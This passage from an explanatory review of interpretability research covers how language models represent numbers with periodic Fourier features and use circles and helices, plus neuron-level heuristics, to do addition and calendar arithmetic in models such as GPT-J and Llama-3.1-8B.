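This example has power at period 10 but no visible spike, because its spectrum falls smoothly, from 2,669 at a frequency of 0.099 to 2,618 at 0.1 and 2,568 at 0.101. Setting B to 1 produces a real spike, with the power still 2,618 at 0.1 but only about 27 and 26 at the neighbouring frequencies. The limit is still 109. The embedding of 264 is now 26 + 4 = 30, and there are only 109 possible sums, from 0 to 108. Numbers with the same sum all end in different digits, so a classifier can get at most one number right for each sum.

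| B (with A = 1) | Embedding of 264 | Φ_10 | Most numbers a linear classifier can get right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4.026 | 8,250 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 30 | 8,250 | 109 |
| 10 | 264 | 8,250 | 109 |

### Three models trained on the same text

To see whether this happens in practice, Fu and colleagues trained three kinds of model on about 10 billion tokens of the same web text, all with the Llama-3 tokenizer. One was a transformer, and another was a Gated DeltaNet, which replaces standard attention with a fixed-size memory that it updates at every token. The third was an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network that also carries information forward from token to token.

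They then fitted linear probes to the embeddings of 0 to 999, holding out a tenth of the numbers at a time for testing. The held-out test is essential because each embedding has 1,024 coordinates, which is more than the number of embeddings, so a linear classifier can usually fit its training numbers perfectly even if their labels are arbitrary. In practice, geometric convergence therefore means that the probe also works on held-out numbers.

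The results are in Cohen's kappa, which adjusts accuracy for guessing:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T).

For any T, κ is 0 for classification at chance and 100% for perfect classification. For last digits, an accuracy of 55% gives a κ of 50%.

| Source of the number vectors | Spike at period 10 | κ for n mod 2 | κ for n mod 10 | Accuracy for n mod 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | yes | 96% | 85% | 87% |
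| Gated DeltaNet | yes | 95% | 78% | 80% |
| LSTM | yes | chance | chance | about 10% |
| How often each number occurs in the text | yes | chance | chance | about 10% |

The LSTM has a larger Φ_10 than the transformer, so a weaker pattern cannot explain the LSTM's failure. The models differ instead in their within-class scatter. Along the direction that best separates the classes, the ratio of between-class to within-class variance is about a hundred times smaller in the LSTM.

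The LSTM's within-class scatter is also very uneven, about 8,600 times as large in some directions as in others. The class averages seem to differ mainly in directions where individual numbers vary a great deal for other reasons, just as size overwhelms the last digit when each number is represented by its own value. The unevenness would not matter if the averages differed along a direction with little scatter.

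The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the LSTM has 232 million parameters, while the other two models have about 320 million, and the LSTM was trained with a different optimizer (the procedure that updates the weights). When trained with the LSTM's optimizer, the transformer and the Gated DeltaNet still reached a κ of 72% and 70% for the last digit, so the optimizer does not explain the gap. A 4-layer LSTM did no better than the 12-layer one.

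Adding residual connections to the LSTM, so that each layer adds to a running vector as in a transformer, raised its κ sharply, to 85% for even and odd numbers and 39% for last digits. Recurrence alone therefore doesn't prevent a model from learning separable remainders.

### Which remainders can a probe find?

In the transformer, the probe scored 96% for n mod 2, 64% for n mod 5 and 85% for n mod 10, but was near chance for n mod 3, 7 and 9. These three moduli share no factor with 10 other than 1, so knowing a number's last digit doesn't help predict its remainder.

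The score for 5 is surprisingly low, since a number's last digit determines its remainder when divided by 5. A probe that gets 87% of last digits right also gets at least 87% of these remainders right, which is a κ of about 84%. The probe trained directly on n mod 5 may do worse because each of its classes combines two last digits, such as 2 and 7, whose embeddings can be far apart. So a modest score doesn't mean the information is missing.

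The 35% score for n mod 4 is only slightly higher than the roughly 32% that a probe would get if it could only tell odd numbers from even ones and guessed between the two remaining options.

Fu and colleagues also probed eight larger or more extensively trained models. Five of them show the range of κ:

| Model | mod 2 | mod 3 | mod 5 | mod 7 | mod 9 | mod 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99.4% | −3.5% | 98.5% | −9.4% | −6.9% | 99.9% |
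| Llama-3.2-1B | 100% | 34.3% | 99.7% | −7.1% | −2.9% | 99.8% |
| Mamba-2.8B | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.9% | 5.7% | 30.6% | 99.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | −10.2% | 10.5% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 98.8% | 99.8% | 84.4% | 92.0% | 99.9% |

All eight models have nearly perfect scores for 2, 5 and 10. The negative scores are slightly worse than guessing, perhaps because the numbers nearest to n tend to have similar embeddings but never share its remainder.

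The results show that remainders after division by 3, 7 and 9 are harder for models to learn, but not impossible. DeepSeek-V3 encodes all three, although the spikes it shares with other models are at 2, 5 and 10. This is consistent with the theorem, which requires some power at the harmonics but not a visible peak. A weak pattern can be easy to decode if there is little other variation in the same direction, so a model can encode a remainder without showing a spike.

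A further test used numbers up to 999,999, with the probe reading a middle layer at the last token. Fu and colleagues consider this a harder test because the last token does not identify the whole number. Llama-3-8B scored 99.1% for n mod 10 and 92.1% for n mod 1,000. In Llama-3, the last token of a six-digit number is its last three digits, which are enough to determine both remainders. For n mod 7, which depends on the whole number, accuracy was at chance in all seven models tested.

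### Earlier claims based on spectra

Fu and colleagues call Fourier spikes "a weak diagnostic" and cite two earlier papers as examples of inferring too much from them, but the criticism applies to only part of those two papers.

It applies best to Zhou and colleagues' claim that Fourier features are common in the embeddings of pretrained models. Their cross-model evidence for this was a set of spectra. The newer probe results support the claim for GPT-2 and several other models. They do not cover GPT-OSS, Llama-4, xLSTM, Kimi-Linear, GloVe or FastText, for which the survey showed only spikes in the spectra.

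For two other models, GPT-J and Phi-2, Zhou and colleagues analyzed the spectra of attention and MLP layer outputs and the models' addition errors. The errors were multiples of 10 in 93% of cases for GPT-J and 73% for Phi-2. This pattern fits a model that gets the last digit right and the size wrong, but the evidence is indirect. Their main results, on GPT-2 XL, are stronger evidence because they removed particular frequencies from its layers and measured the loss of accuracy.

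*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), the other paper criticised, studied a small transformer trained to add numbers modulo 113. The transformer's embeddings had six prominent frequencies, but later parts of the network made significant use of only five, so a spectrum of the embeddings alone would have given the wrong count. Nanda and colleagues also based their conclusion on ablations. Removing the frequencies the network used reduced its performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it.

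The same is true of Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They used a spectrum to help choose a helix's periods, then tested the fitted helix with activation patching. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no causal effect.

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* reports 63 shared frequencies, which are only spectral evidence, but its probes also worked on held-out numbers, as did Levy and Geva's. The evidence for Gould and colleagues' mod-10 features comes from probes and edits rather than spectra, so the limitation of spectral evidence doesn't affect them either.

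A linear probe can separate classes that don't form a circle. For example, it would easily separate ten groups of numbers that lie in ten unrelated directions. Adding by rotation also requires the groups to be in order around a circle and later layers to use that order.

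## How do language models add with these features?

To add by rotation, a model gives each number an angle on a circle, adds the two angles and reads off the number at the resulting position. Studies of small transformers trained on modular addition, where sums wrap around like hours on a clock, first showed how a neural network could do this. Later studies found that GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and other pretrained models use similar components for ordinary addition. There is good evidence about which features these models use, but less about how the models combine them.

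### Adding angles in a small network

On the circle of period 10, 7 is at 252° and 8 is at 288°. The angles add up to 540°, which is the same position as 180°. That is the position of 5, the last digit of 15.

A network stores the cosine and sine of each angle rather than the angle itself, which makes the addition harder. The vector for 7 is (−0.31, −0.95) and the vector for 8 is (0.31, −0.95). Adding them gives (0, −1.90), which points to 270°, halfway between the two numbers. To reach 180°, the network has to multiply:

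cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A · cos B + cos A · sin B

For 7 and 8, the cosine is (−0.31)(0.31) − (−0.95)(−0.95) = −1.00, and the two terms of the sine cancel. The result is the point (−1, 0), at 180°.

Nanda and colleagues found that their one-layer transformer approximates these products in its attention and MLP layers at five frequencies. For each candidate answer c, it then computes cos(w(a + b − c)), where w sets the frequency, and adds the results across the five frequencies. All five waves peak together only at the right answer. This formula accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's logits. When the researchers replaced the logits with the formula's values, the test loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

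In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this procedure the Clock algorithm and found a different one in similar networks. They trained transformers to add numbers modulo 59 and fixed the attention weights in some of them, which prevented attention from multiplying the inputs. These networks averaged the two vectors instead.

The same example shows why averaging can work. The average of the vectors for 7 and 8 points to 270°, and doubling that angle gives the right answer, 180°. The average for 2 and 3, whose sum also ends in 5, points to 90°, which also doubles to 180°. All pairs with the same remainder have averages on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify the line. Zhong and colleagues call this the Pizza algorithm because the regions closest to each line look like slices.

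The Pizza algorithm fails for numbers on opposite sides of a circle, such as 2 and 7 at period 10, because their average is at the centre and has no direction. Networks can compensate by using several circles, since two numbers opposite on one need not be opposite on another. Zhong and colleagues found that a Pizza network had an accuracy of 32.8% when they kept only one circle and 91.4% with three.

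Clock and Pizza networks both embed numbers on circles, so circular embeddings alone do not show how a model adds. This matters for language models because the multiplication step is much harder to observe in them.

### Size and remainder in GPT-2 XL

Ordinary addition does not wrap around, so a model needs the size of the sum as well as its remainders. Zhou and colleagues studied how GPT-2 XL obtains both. They fine-tuned the pretrained model (trained it further) on word problems that add two numbers up to 260, such as "Put together 15 and 93". It then answered 99.74% of unseen problems correctly.

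For each layer, the researchers multiplied the outputs of the attention heads and the MLP block by the unembedding matrix to see which numbers each output promoted. In the example, the MLP block in layer 33 favoured even numbers. The attention heads in layer 40 favoured numbers with the same remainder as 108 when divided by 5 or 10. Other components favoured all the numbers near 108.

A Fourier transform of these scores separates the two kinds of contribution. Low-frequency components, which Zhou and colleagues define as having periods longer than about 10, produce a broad peak around the right answer. High-frequency components, mostly with periods near 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, distinguish neighbouring numbers by their remainders. In the example, the five strongest components of the final logits are enough to produce a peak at exactly 108.

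To test whether the model needs both kinds, they filtered the outputs of every layer. The filter removes the chosen frequencies from each output's number logits while changing the output as little as possible.

| Components filtered | Accuracy without low frequencies | Accuracy without high frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads only | 99.12% | 78.36% |
| MLP blocks only | 35.89% | 98.10% |
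| Both | 5.94% | 27.08% |

The MLP blocks therefore supply most of the information about size, and the attention heads supply most of the information about remainders. But the MLP blocks must also carry information about remainders, which the model can use when the heads do not provide it. Filtering high frequencies from the MLP blocks lowers accuracy by less than 2 percentage points when the attention heads are intact, but by about 51 points when the heads' high frequencies have already been filtered out.

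The errors fit this explanation. Without low frequencies in the MLP blocks, the answers tended to be wrong by 10, 50 or 100, with the right last digit. Without high frequencies in the attention heads, they were wrong by less than 6.

The same model trained from scratch on the addition problems reached 94.44% accuracy. Its layer outputs, like its embeddings, had no high-frequency peaks, and all its answers were within 2 of the right one. It had learned to estimate the sum closely but not to correct the estimate with remainders.

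Pretraining made a larger difference in GPT-2 Small, which reached only 53.95% accuracy when trained from scratch. When Zhou and colleagues gave it pretrained token embeddings, kept them fixed and trained all the other weights from scratch, it reached 100% with each of five random seeds. The pretrained embeddings evidently contain something the smaller model could not learn from the addition problems alone. The periodic components are a likely explanation, but the experiment did not test them separately from the rest of the embeddings.

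### A helix in three larger models

Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for the same features in models they had not fine-tuned. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the sums correctly, respectively.

They describe the residual vector for a number a as

helix(a) = C · B(a),

where B(a) is the list

a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100).

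The first entry grows linearly with the number, and the others place the number on circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix C, fit by regression, assigns each entry a direction in the residual stream. With only one circle, the points would form an ordinary helix, going around the circle as they advance along the line.

The periods 2, 5 and 10 came from peaks in GPT-J's spectrum. Kantamneni and Tegmark chose 100 partly because it also had a large magnitude and partly because we write numbers in base 10.

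They tested the helix with activation patching. They ran a model on a sum with a different first number, replaced that number's vector with the fitted helix for a, and measured how much the logit of the correct answer to a + b rose. For comparison, they patched in the real vector for a and three other approximations of it. These were the same circles without the linear term, a polynomial in a, and the vector's nine main directions of variation, found by principal component analysis (PCA). The table gives the largest rise at any layer of GPT-J:

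| Task | Real vector | Helix | Circles only | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

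For addition, the helix produces 86% of the effect of the real vector. Most of this comes from the circles. The linear term adds little, which is unsurprising for numbers below 100 because the circle of period 100 already gives each one a different position.

Removing the helix directions from GPT-J's vectors damaged addition about as much as removing the vectors entirely. The helix also worked for numbers left out when fitting C, so it is not just a way of memorising a hundred vectors. But PCA did better than the helix on division, multiplication and the equation, so GPT-J's number vectors must contain other structure that these tasks use.

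### 47 + 38 on four circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by turning the helices for a and b into a helix for a + b. For 47 + 38, the Clock algorithm gives these angles:

| Period | Angle of 47 | Angle of 38 | Sum | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | 1 |
| 5 | 144° | 216° | 360° = 0° | 0 |
| 10 | 252° | 288° | 540° = 180° | 5 |
| 100 | 169.2° | 136.8° | 306° | 85 |

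The circle of period 100 already gives 85, since 306/3.6 = 85, and the shorter circles correct small errors in its angle. For example, the circle of period 2 rules out 84 and 86, because both are even. The algorithm does not need to carry a 1 from the units to the tens, because the circle of period 100 adds the full numbers rather than separate digits.

To choose an answer, the model can score each candidate c by how well it matches all four angles. If the circles have equal weight, the score is

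s(c) = cos(2π(85 − c)/2) + cos(2π(85 − c)/5) + cos(2π(85 − c)/10) + cos(2π(85 − c)/100).

| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 84 or 86 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 80 or 90 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 75 or 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 185 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Only the linear term can separate 85 from 185.

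The scores also suggest that errors of 10 are likely, because the closest competitors to 85 within the same hundred are 75 and 95, which differ from it only on the longest circle. When GPT-J gives a wrong number, it is 10 too low 45.7% of the time and 10 too high 27.9% of the time. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether a failure to carry could explain the low answers, but these were not significantly more common when the units digits added up to 10 or more. This points to a problem in reading the answer from the helix.

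Adding along a straight line would be less reliable. In GPT-J, adding positions on a line gave the right result less than 20% of the time for sums below 100, compared with over 80% for GPT-J itself, even though the line fits the main directions of the number vectors almost perfectly (R² = 0.997). Small errors in position can move the answer to a neighbouring number.

### What each part of GPT-J does

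Kantamneni and Tegmark traced the computation in GPT-J, which has 28 layers, in most detail. It has three stages:

1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token of the prompt.
2. MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 use them to build the helix for a + b, with some help from a few attention heads.
3. MLP blocks in layers 19 to 27 read the new helix and raise the logit of the answer. A few late heads also pass it to the output.

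Only a small part of GPT-J is essential for addition. Patching 20 of its 448 heads produced 83.9% of the effect of patching them all, and patching 11 of its 28 MLP blocks produced 95% of the effect of patching all 28. With about 1% of the MLP neurons active and the rest fixed at their averages, the model still completed 80% of the prompts. The inputs to these neurons are periodic in a, b and a + b, most often with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100.

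MLP blocks are important for addition in GPT-J, whereas Zhou and colleagues found that attention heads supply most of the remainders in GPT-2 XL. The two models could work differently, or the heads in GPT-2 XL could be writing remainders that other components computed. The filtering experiment showed only which components write the remainders to the output. In GPT-J, the late heads write out the helix that earlier MLP blocks have built.

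The second stage is the weakest part of the explanation. Kantamneni and Tegmark showed that this stage takes in helices for a and b and outputs a helix for a + b, but they could not isolate the multiplications that would combine the first two into the third. A step like the one in the Pizza algorithm could also produce the helix for a + b. There is therefore stronger evidence that GPT-J represents the sum as a helix than that it computes the sum exactly as the Clock algorithm does.

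The fit is also weaker for Llama-3.1-8B. The helix works well for its input numbers, but patching in a helix for a + b at the last token has less effect than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest, but did not test, that Llama may use additional methods because its MLP blocks are gated, meaning they multiply two sets of values together.

### Arithmetic from many simple rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm. They think many neurons each recognise a simple pattern and slightly raise the scores of answers that fit it. The right answer gets the highest score because it fits more of these patterns, or fits them better, than other answers do.

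"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Activation patching in Llama-3-8B showed that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLP blocks in the second half of the model produce the answer. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these layers were enough to preserve most of the model's performance.

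Nikankin and colleagues then plotted when each neuron was active for different pairs of numbers. They found several types of rule:

- **Range:** one neuron responds to subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180.
- **Remainder:** a neuron may respond when a number is even, for example.
- **Digit pattern:** a neuron may respond to numbers with 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place.
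- **Equal numbers:** some neurons respond when both numbers are the same, and in subtraction may promote 0.
- **Several results:** in division, some neurons promote a small set of unrelated answers.

For 226 − 68, a neuron that favours answers from 150 to 180 and another that favours answers ending in 8 would both support the correct answer, 158. Together they narrow the options to 158, 168 and 178.

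An automatic procedure assigned 91% of the important neurons to at least one type. It required at least 60% overlap between the prompts that activated a neuron most and the prompts that fit the rule, so many matches are approximate. The researchers also wrote the list of rules after looking at the neurons, and they acknowledge that their ideas of a sensible rule may have influenced the list.

Ablating all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on prompts that fit that type's rule by an average of 29 percentage points from a baseline of 95%, and had a smaller effect on other prompts. Nikankin and colleagues also chose neurons for each prompt based only on the rules it fits. Ablating these lowered accuracy far more than ablating the same number of neurons with unrelated rules.

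Wrong answers had more matching neurons on average than right ones, although the researchers had expected the model to fail when too few rules applied. But when the model got an answer wrong, the neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer.

### One computation at two levels?

The two accounts predict different effects from removing part of the model. If a model adds with circles, losing one circle should affect sums of every kind in a regular way. Without the short circles, for example, it should get the size of the answer roughly right but the last digit wrong. If it relies on separate rules, losing the neurons for one rule should mainly harm the sums that rule covers.

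Experiments have confirmed both predictions, which are compatible because they concern different parts of the model. Zhou and colleagues removed whole frequencies from the layer outputs, while Nikankin and colleagues removed individual neurons. A circle can depend on many neurons that each cover only part of it.

Suppose a neuron's input is a cosine wave of period 10 that peaks at sums ending in 5. If the neuron activates only when this input is high, it will respond to sums ending in 4, 5 or 6. Nikankin and colleagues could classify the neuron as following a rule about last digits, while Kantamneni and Tegmark could describe its input as one wave from the helix. Removing the neuron would mostly harm the model's accuracy on sums with those endings. Likewise, a neuron whose input wave has a longer period could appear to follow a rule about a range of numbers.

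For much of GPT-J, the two accounts may therefore describe the same computation at different levels, with the helix as the representation and the rules as what individual neurons do with it. Nikankin and colleagues partly accept this, since they consider Fourier features a real but incomplete part of the mechanism and say that some heuristics rely on them. However, they analysed GPT-J's neurons only from layer 17 onwards. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, most of those layers read the answer from the finished helix, and only layers 17 and 18 help build it. The rules are therefore little evidence of how the model combines the two helices.

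This doesn't settle whether the neurons together carry out a general algorithm like the Clock equations, which work for any two numbers, or a collection of rules that works only where the rules cover the answer well. The case for extra rules is strongest in Llama. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that some of the important neurons in Llama-3-8B have activation patterns unlike any they found in GPT-J, which fits the helix's weaker performance in Llama-3.1-8B.

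The experiments also used different problems. Kantamneni and Tegmark used numbers below 100 and told GPT-J to output only a number, and it got 80.5% of the sums right. Nikankin and colleagues used numbers up to 300 with no instruction, and GPT-J got 23% of the sums right. Both groups mainly analysed problems that the models answered correctly, but the wider range may still include sums for which GPT-J has no reliable general method. A fairer comparison would apply both analyses to the same prompts and check whether rotating a circle changes which rule neurons respond.

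### Does a cleaner pattern reduce errors?

If models calculate with these waves, making the waves more accurate should improve their answers. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* tested this on multiplication and division in three models. Štefánik and colleagues trained sinusoidal probes to read the correct result from each layer. For every number from 0 to 999, they then constructed a vector that the probe would read as that number.

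When a model was about to give a wrong answer, they mixed the constructed vector for the right answer, e(y), into the activation h:

new activation = α · h + (1 − α) · e(y).

A smaller α makes the replacement stronger. With the best α for each case, the intervention corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and up to 42% of division errors, depending on the layer and model. Vectors from the study's stricter probe nearly always worked better than vectors from Kadlčík and colleagues' earlier probe.

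The experiment shows that later layers can use an answer in sinusoidal form. It doesn't show that a cleaner pattern would help a model find the answer, because the researchers supplied the right answer. Any representation that the later layers can read would probably produce some improvement. The researchers also didn't try the intervention on addition, so it is not direct evidence for the Clock algorithm.

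Štefánik and colleagues used their probes to find layers of Llama 3.2 3B where a correct result often became wrong. They then removed one such layer at a time, trying three for multiplication and three for division. For multiplication, removing one of the layers raised accuracy from 90.4% to 92.9%, but removing either of the others did not help. For division, all three removals helped, cutting errors by 27% to 64%, although the model had started with an accuracy of only 5.9%. Removing a layer changes much more than the waves, so the cause of the improvement is uncertain.

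Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted four misread number embeddings in Llama 3.2 1B, making them more regular. This is a better test for addition because the adjustment gave the model no information about the sums. It helped the model add, but most of the errors remained.

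## Do counting up, adding and calendar questions share one mechanism?

Adding two numbers and working out a date share a mechanism in at least one model. In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Feucht, Haklay and colleagues found that when Llama-3.1-8B is asked which month comes six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. It is less clear whether counting up uses the same mechanism. Successor heads and addition both use patterns that repeat every ten numbers, and moving to the next number is a simple operation on those patterns. But Feucht and colleagues did not examine successor heads, so the link to counting up is still mostly mathematical.

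### Weekdays and months on circles

A model could answer questions about months without ordinary addition, by moving around a circle of twelve points. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found such circles with sparse autoencoders. They grouped similar dictionary directions, then rebuilt the model's activations from one group at a time. In layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century each lie in order around a circle. Mistral 7B also has circles for days and months.

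Two unrelated features can also look like a two-dimensional shape when plotted together. Engels and colleagues therefore checked whether they could split the weekday feature into two statistically independent parts, as a location can be split into latitude and longitude, or into parts that are never active together. The weekday points were harder to split in either way than typical groups were.

Engels and colleagues report that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for modular addition with days and months. When they moved a model's hidden state along the circle, its answers changed in the predicted way. The position on the circle clearly affects the answer, but the model need not add by rotating around it. If an edit moves August to September, the answer to "six months after" should move from February to March, whether the model rotates around the circle or looks up September's number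 and adds six.

Engels and colleagues also suggested that the weekday circle represents time continuously, so that an early hour shifts a day towards the previous day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B with sentences that gave a clock time and a day. The time moved the day's angle by at most 6.3°, compared with 44° to 60° between neighbouring days, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", had effects of similar size.

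Moving the activation halfway to the next day hardly changed the hour the model predicted for a train. Moving it the same distance in a direction off the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the weekdays are seven separate states arranged in a circle. This doesn't rule out rotation from one state to another, since a calendar question needs only whole days. But it means that a smooth curve through a model's representations can include positions the model makes little use of.

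### Six months after August

Feucht and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on months, weekdays, hours on a 24-hour clock and ordinary sums. The calendar and clock questions combined every starting item with every offset up to twice the length of the cycle. If January is 1 and Monday is 1, each question has an ordinary sum, which may or may not run past the end of the cycle:

| Task | Accuracy when the sum stays within the cycle | Accuracy when it runs past the end |
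|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 55.0% |
| Weekdays | 95.2% | 64.9% |
| Hours | 100% | 60.6% |

If the model placed the months on a circle, adding four months would be the same rotation from January as from November, so the two questions should be about equally easy. The table instead suggests that December is an end point for the model. But questions that run past December also tend to have larger offsets, so these errors alone don't show how the model finds the answer.

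To locate the computation, the researchers used distributed alignment search, which looks for a small subspace that carries one variable, such as the starting month. They ran the model on an original prompt and a second prompt, then replaced only the part of the original activation that lay in the subspace:

h = h_o + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh_o).

Here h_o is the activation from the original prompt, h_c is the activation from the second prompt, and the columns of R are perpendicular directions that span the subspace. Suppose the original prompt asks for two months after April and the second for six months after October. If the subspace carries the starting month, the replacement should make the model answer "December", which is two months after October.

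The search adjusts R, while the model's own weights stay fixed, until replacements produce the expected answers as often as possible. Because it optimises for that result, success on new prompts matters most. Feucht and colleagues trained each subspace on 3,584 pairs of prompts and tested it on 512 others. In layer 18, at the last token of the prompt, replacements produced the expected answer at these rates:

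| Task | Starting item, before the MLP block | Offset, before the MLP block | Answer, after the MLP block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

For addition, the first two columns refer to the two numbers. The lower rates in those columns may mean that the model has already begun to combine the numbers.

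After the MLP block, the success rate for replacing the starting month drops by about 80 percentage points, and replacing the answer becomes possible instead. The block therefore seems to combine the starting item and the offset. The subspaces for different tasks also overlap much more than random ones would, despite being trained separately.

Feucht and colleagues found a circle at the position of the month or weekday itself in many successive layers, but at the last token they found no reliable circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, after the model had already combined its inputs. Their probes searched only the five main directions of variation, so they could have missed a fainter circle at layer 18.

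### Swapping sums and dates

If layer 18 represents "six months after August" as 14, that 14 should be interchangeable with the 14 from an ordinary sum. Feucht and colleagues tested this with activation patching, replacing only the subspaces that carry the two tasks' answers.

The first experiment patched activations from sums into calendar and clock questions. For example, patching the activation from "6 + 8 =" into a question about any month should produce "February", since 14 wraps around to 2. The model converted the sum to the expected month, day or hour at least 40% of the time, and for months it did about as well as without intervention. For months and weekdays, it did not just output the sum as a number.

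Patching in the other direction, from calendar questions into an addition problem, is more revealing because it can distinguish different sums that give the same month. Two months after January and two months after the following January are both March, but the sums are 3 and 15. A model that added on a circle of twelve positions would represent both as the same position. When Feucht and colleagues patched in such prompts, Llama-3.1-8B gave different numbers, so the two sums were still distinct at layer 18.

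The model gave the expected sum in over 60% of these interventions, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. For example, the activation from "six months after August" raised the probability of both 14 and 114. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model may not represent a hundreds digit for calendar questions because they never require one. The error also fits the number circles, on which 14 and 114 have the same position.

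Patching also helps explain some of the model's mistakes. Llama-3.1-8B gets "twenty months after October" wrong, but the patched activation contains the correct sum, 30. The activation contained the correct sum in 63% of interventions using months questions that the model had answered incorrectly. In those cases, the model added correctly but then failed to convert the sum to a month.

### A strange numbering of weekdays

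Weekdays were harder to match with numbers. Patching worked best with Monday as 5 rather than 1, while steering (changing an activation towards a chosen value) worked best with Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues call this messy and do not claim to know how the model numbers the days.

The two schemes may be less contradictory than they look. If Monday is 5, then Saturday is 10, Sunday is 11 and the next Monday is 12. The steering experiment for weekdays changed only the circles of periods 2, 5 and 10, where 10, 11 and 12 sit at the same positions as 0, 1 and 2. The model could therefore have treated the steering targets 0 to 6 as the sums 10 to 16, which also run from Saturday to Friday under the first scheme. This is only an arithmetical possibility, and it doesn't explain why Monday would be 5.

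### Probes that never saw a calendar

Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes for steering, using only ordinary sums. For each period T, one probe predicted the sine of 2π(a + b)/T and another predicted the cosine. Periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 were easy to recover from the middle layers.

The researchers then used these probes to edit the model's activations on calendar questions. "Four months after March" has a sum of 7. To change the sum to 6, they set the angle for each relevant period to the angle for 6 and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The model should then answer "June" instead of "July". Averaged over all prompts, the edits moved probability to the intended answer for months, weekdays and hours, as well as for sums.

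Steering was less reliable on individual prompts. It worked for most targets with "seven months after January" but largely failed with "three months after January". The researchers also had to make the edited components ten times their size in the original activation. The circles for addition affect calendar answers, but at their normal size they may not be enough to override the other information the later layers use.

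### Twenty-eight neurons

The MLP block in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B has more than 14,000 neurons. Feucht and colleagues selected the 28 neurons (about 0.2%) whose outputs lay at least substantially in the subspace for the answers to sums. They made the same selection for the other tasks and found 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All of these except one hours neuron were among the 28 for addition.

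They then set the activations of the 28 neurons to zero, and in a separate test did the same to every other neuron in the block:

| Task | Normal accuracy | Without the 28 neurons | With only the 28 neurons in that MLP block | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, numbers 1 to 100 | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 0.5% |
| Months, offsets 1 to 12 | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays, offsets 1 to 7 | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 14.3% |
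| Hours, offsets 1 to 24 | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 4.2% |

The second test matters because removing any part of a busy layer might do harm. Removing more than 99% of this block hardly affected weekdays or months, so the damage in the first test comes from these particular neurons. But accuracy stays well above chance without them, and both tests leave the rest of the model intact. The 28 neurons are therefore the main part of the addition step in one layer, but not the whole mechanism.

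The neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the circle with its own period. One period-10 neuron has the same activation pattern for seven hours after 06:00 and seven months after June, because both sums are 13. It is also active for seventeen hours after 16:00, where the sum is 33. Two other neurons separate odd sums from even ones, and without them the model shifts probability from the correct month to its neighbours.

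Some of the neurons also suggest how the model does the multiplication step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate in GPT-J. Each neuron in this gated block multiplies two values. In one period-5 neuron, the first value is high when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the second is high when the offset leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by five. Their product is therefore high for some sums that also leave a remainder of 1, and other neurons in the group cover other cases.

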